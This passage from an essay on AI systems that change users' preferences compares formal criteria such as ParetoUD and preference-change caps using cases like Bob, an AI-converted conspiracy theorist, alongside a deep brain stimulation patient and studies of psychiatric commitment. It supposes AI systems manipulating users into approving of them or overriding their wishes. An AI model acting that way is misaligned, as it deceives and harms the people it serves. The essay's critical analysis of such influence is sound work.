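| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that all eight criteria either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Another of their examples suggests that no formula based only on the scores will work.

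Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. If it does, she becomes energetic and favours being nudged, including at times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of natural Bob. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana, at least if she had signed up for it, but hardly anyone would let the AI convert Bob. A criterion that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

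The difference must therefore come from something the scores leave out. Bob's new beliefs are probably false, which matters on a full-information account, and Diana may have agreed to the nudges in advance, which matters on Mele's. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent what people think about being changed. For example, natural Bob can score the AI's actions, but he can't separately object to becoming someone who likes them.

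### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed the ParetoUD criterion to avoid choosing between the earlier and the later person. It permits a policy $\pi$ only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when every step is scored under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. If several policies pass, the AI has to choose one that it couldn't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

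Influenced Bob would give three steps of conspiracy theories a total of 300 and three steps of inaction a total of −300, so he strongly favours the influence. Natural Bob gives the same two options −300 and 30, so he vetoes the influence. He would also veto a single exposure, which would reduce his total from 30 to −80, so only inaction passes.

This criterion is attractive because no version of the person can complain that they would have been better off without the AI. But it also gives a veto to versions of the person that nobody wants to exist. Suppose an AI tutor could teach so badly that a pupil came to hate mathematics. The pupil who hates mathematics would prefer no lessons to good ones, and so could veto good lessons, even though that version of the pupil would not exist if the lessons were good. An AI with more ways to change people therefore tends to face more vetoes.

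Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option left, and say this may be a reason to reconsider building the system. That seems right for a system that can only spread conspiracy theories. It is less convincing for an AI tutor, since education is supposed to change what people care about.

### Letting the final self judge

Kanwal and Tran also think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often. Under their reflective endorsement constraint, the person instead judges at the final time $T$, using the preferences they have then.

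Without other limits, this constraint would permit the AI to convert Bob, who would then have no more complaint than Elsa has. It would also permit the AI to leave him alone, since natural Bob would be satisfied with that. An AI can reduce a person's later dissatisfaction by giving them a better life or by making them easier to please, and both count as success under this definition.

The result also depends on the choice of $T$. A user might be delighted with an AI companion after six months and regret it after two years. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would detect regret that comes and goes, but it wouldn't help with someone like Bob, who has no regrets while the influence continues.

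Bob's protection has to come from their separate cap on preference change, which limits the distance between the preferences that a policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$ would each be expected to produce:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The distance may never exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum of the distances may not exceed a budget $B$. If natural Bob is at 0, influenced Bob is at 1 and the baseline is inaction, Bob is at a distance of 1 after each of the three steps. The sum is 3, so any budget below 3 or maximum below 1 would protect him.

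The same limits would stop the trainer from nudging Diana, unless her baseline is different. Kanwal and Tran allow for different baselines, and suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. If a human trainer would also have persuaded Diana to exercise, the AI has moved her no distance from that baseline. This is a sensible way to distinguish her from Bob, but it depends on the choice of baseline rather than on her endorsement. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination.

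Their limit on factual error would protect Bob more directly, if the conspiracy theories are false. It might not protect Alice, because the assistant could calm her worries without telling her anything untrue, by changing the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

Alice may benefit more from another of Kanwal and Tran's requirements, that a system should preserve a person's ability to shape their own future when it is uncertain what they want or their preferences are unstable. An assistant that doesn't know which of Alice's preferences to follow could order tonight's burger but keep her meal plan and ask her about it next week. Kanwal and Tran don't turn this requirement into a formula, but it has the advantage that the assistant doesn't have to decide which preference should prevail.

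### The patient who chose mania

Doctors in the Netherlands faced a related problem with a patient whose state of mind they could change by adjusting a device. He was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Electrical stimulation from electrodes deep in his brain helped him move, but three years after surgeons implanted them, it made him manic. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports that he behaved chaotically, developed delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. A mood stabiliser did not help. The review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders that follow this treatment.

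Adjusting the stimulation brought back his insight and judgment but left him bedridden, and no setting restored both his judgment and his mobility. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and take care of himself. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they relied on the choice he made then, which was to have it on. He then entered a long-stay psychiatric ward under a legal commitment, as he wished.

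This case supports giving authority to the more competent person, not simply the earlier one. The man made his choice after one period of mania and before the next. He presumably also understood what he was choosing better than natural Bob could understand life as a conspiracy theorist. His doctors would have learned little if he had said, while manic, that he was happy with the stimulation.

One difficulty remains, which is that he agreed to a state in which he could no longer competently change his mind. The doctors could switch the stimulation off and ask him again, but that would leave him bedridden for a while. Being unable to get out of bed may also have made him willing to agree to almost anything, but people often make medical decisions under the pressure of illness, and ignoring his choice for that reason would have left him with no say at all.

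*Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) discusses how brain stimulation may change patients' values, habits and understanding of themselves, and argues that the important question is whether patients experience these changes as disruptive or liberating. This question seems reasonable for someone whom the treatment frees from obsessive-compulsive disorder. It would have been a poor guide for the Parkinson's patient, because mania can feel liberating too.

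### When psychiatric patients look back

With involuntary psychiatric treatment, the doubts are usually about the person before treatment. A traditional argument for committing people to hospital is that they will be glad of it once they recover. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested whether this happens. They interviewed 433 patients, 293 voluntary and 140 involuntary, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They reinterviewed 270 of the patients some weeks after discharge, when nobody could legally compel them to have treatment.

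Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52 percent) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 patients (5 percent) changed their minds in the other direction. Opinions moved mostly one way, which gives some support to the later person's authority. But among patients who had denied needing hospital and were committed involuntarily, 61 percent still denied it.

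On average, the patients reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, and their feelings about the admission had not improved. Many had evidently come to accept that they needed to be in hospital, but not the way they were admitted. If a researcher had asked only whether they had needed treatment, 33 patients would have seemed to endorse an influence that some of them still resented.

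Patients' stable answers about coercion also help explain why their other answer changed. If treatment had only improved their mood, they would probably have described the whole admission more favorably. Gardner and colleagues couldn't rule out that some patients had been unsure from the start and found it easier to admit this once nobody was pressing them. In that case, those patients' views changed less than their answers suggest.

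There are reasons to trust these later answers more than Bob's after the AI has influenced him. Hospital treatment is meant to restore people's judgment. It also didn't guarantee a particular answer, since 31 of the 64 patients still thought they hadn't needed it, whereas the AI's influence always makes Bob approve. Some of those 31 may have been right, because hospitals sometimes admit people by mistake.

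Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer on what later approval can justify. He thinks it doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but it may show that others were right not to give that refusal too much weight. This requires a reasonable number of people to change their minds, and most of the committed patients who had denied needing to be in hospital did not. An AI company that overrode its users' wishes on the grounds that they would be grateful later would need much better evidence than this. Even if the users did approve of the result, that wouldn't show that they accepted the method.

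### What the three families say about time

On Frankfurt's account, a desire to read conspiracy theories is alien to natural Bob and belongs to influenced Bob. Both can be true because they describe Bob at different times, so the account doesn't settle whether the AI should have changed him. Dworkin's 1976 version gives less weight to the later endorsement if the AI's manipulation produced it.

Mele looks at how the change happened. On his view, the earlier person has no general veto, but their consent can make bypassing acceptable, which fits the Parkinson's patient well. In 1991 Christman gave authority to the person at the time of the change, but in 2009 he gave it to the later person. Influenced Bob might learn exactly what the AI did and thank it for helping him see the truth. Christman could reject that answer only if something was still distorting Bob's reflection, such as a new habit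 of treating every critic as part of a plot.

A full-information theorist has to start from either the earlier or the later person, as with Elsa. The choice makes no difference if both would want the same thing once informed. That is probably true of Bob, because the earlier and later Bob would both learn that the theories are false. It may not be true of Derek, who wants poetry when he is young even though he knows it won't make him happy, and hates it when he is older even though he knows how much he once wanted it. So an ideal advisor based on the young Derek could recommend poetry when one based on the older Derek would not.

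### Aspiration

In all of these accounts, the earlier and later person can seem to compete over whose judgment counts. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a kind of change in which they are more like partners, where people work to care about something new. As Katsafanas (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, such people only partly understand the value they are trying to acquire, so they are also working to understand it better.

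Callard uses this idea to answer a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new value follows from values I already have, it isn't really new, but if it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to me rather than something I did. Callard replies that an aspiring person's values can depend on those of the person they are trying to become. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who hasn't had much interest in classical music but decides to learn to appreciate it. They can't yet hear what an experienced listener hears, but they go to concerts because they suspect it is there. Daniel's interest in jazz began the same way.

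When this person later loves the music, their endorsement doesn't overrule their earlier self, who was already trying to learn to love it. That makes it better evidence than influenced Bob's approval, since natural Bob wanted nothing to do with conspiracy theories. Callard's view may also help with Alice. If she was trying to become someone who enjoys healthy food, the assistant has a reason to give her original instruction extra weight, because it was part of that effort and didn't merely come first.

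Some changes that people choose for themselves are not aspiration. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of the book, contrasts aspiration with taking a drug to reduce a craving for alcohol or cigarettes, where people change one desire to get something else they already want. Similarly, the Parkinson's patient accepted mania because he wanted to be able to move, and presumably had no wish to learn to value mania itself. His choice could still be autonomous, so a lack of aspiration is not enough to condemn a change.

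Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result either. Derek could work towards poetry for years and end up hating it. A cult could attract people who sincerely suspect that it has something to teach them, then use drugs to keep them from leaving, so their early hopes wouldn't explain why they stayed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what people hoped for at the start and whether they could still have turned back later. It is best to ask them at the time, because someone who has drifted into a new taste may later wrongly remember having looked for it.
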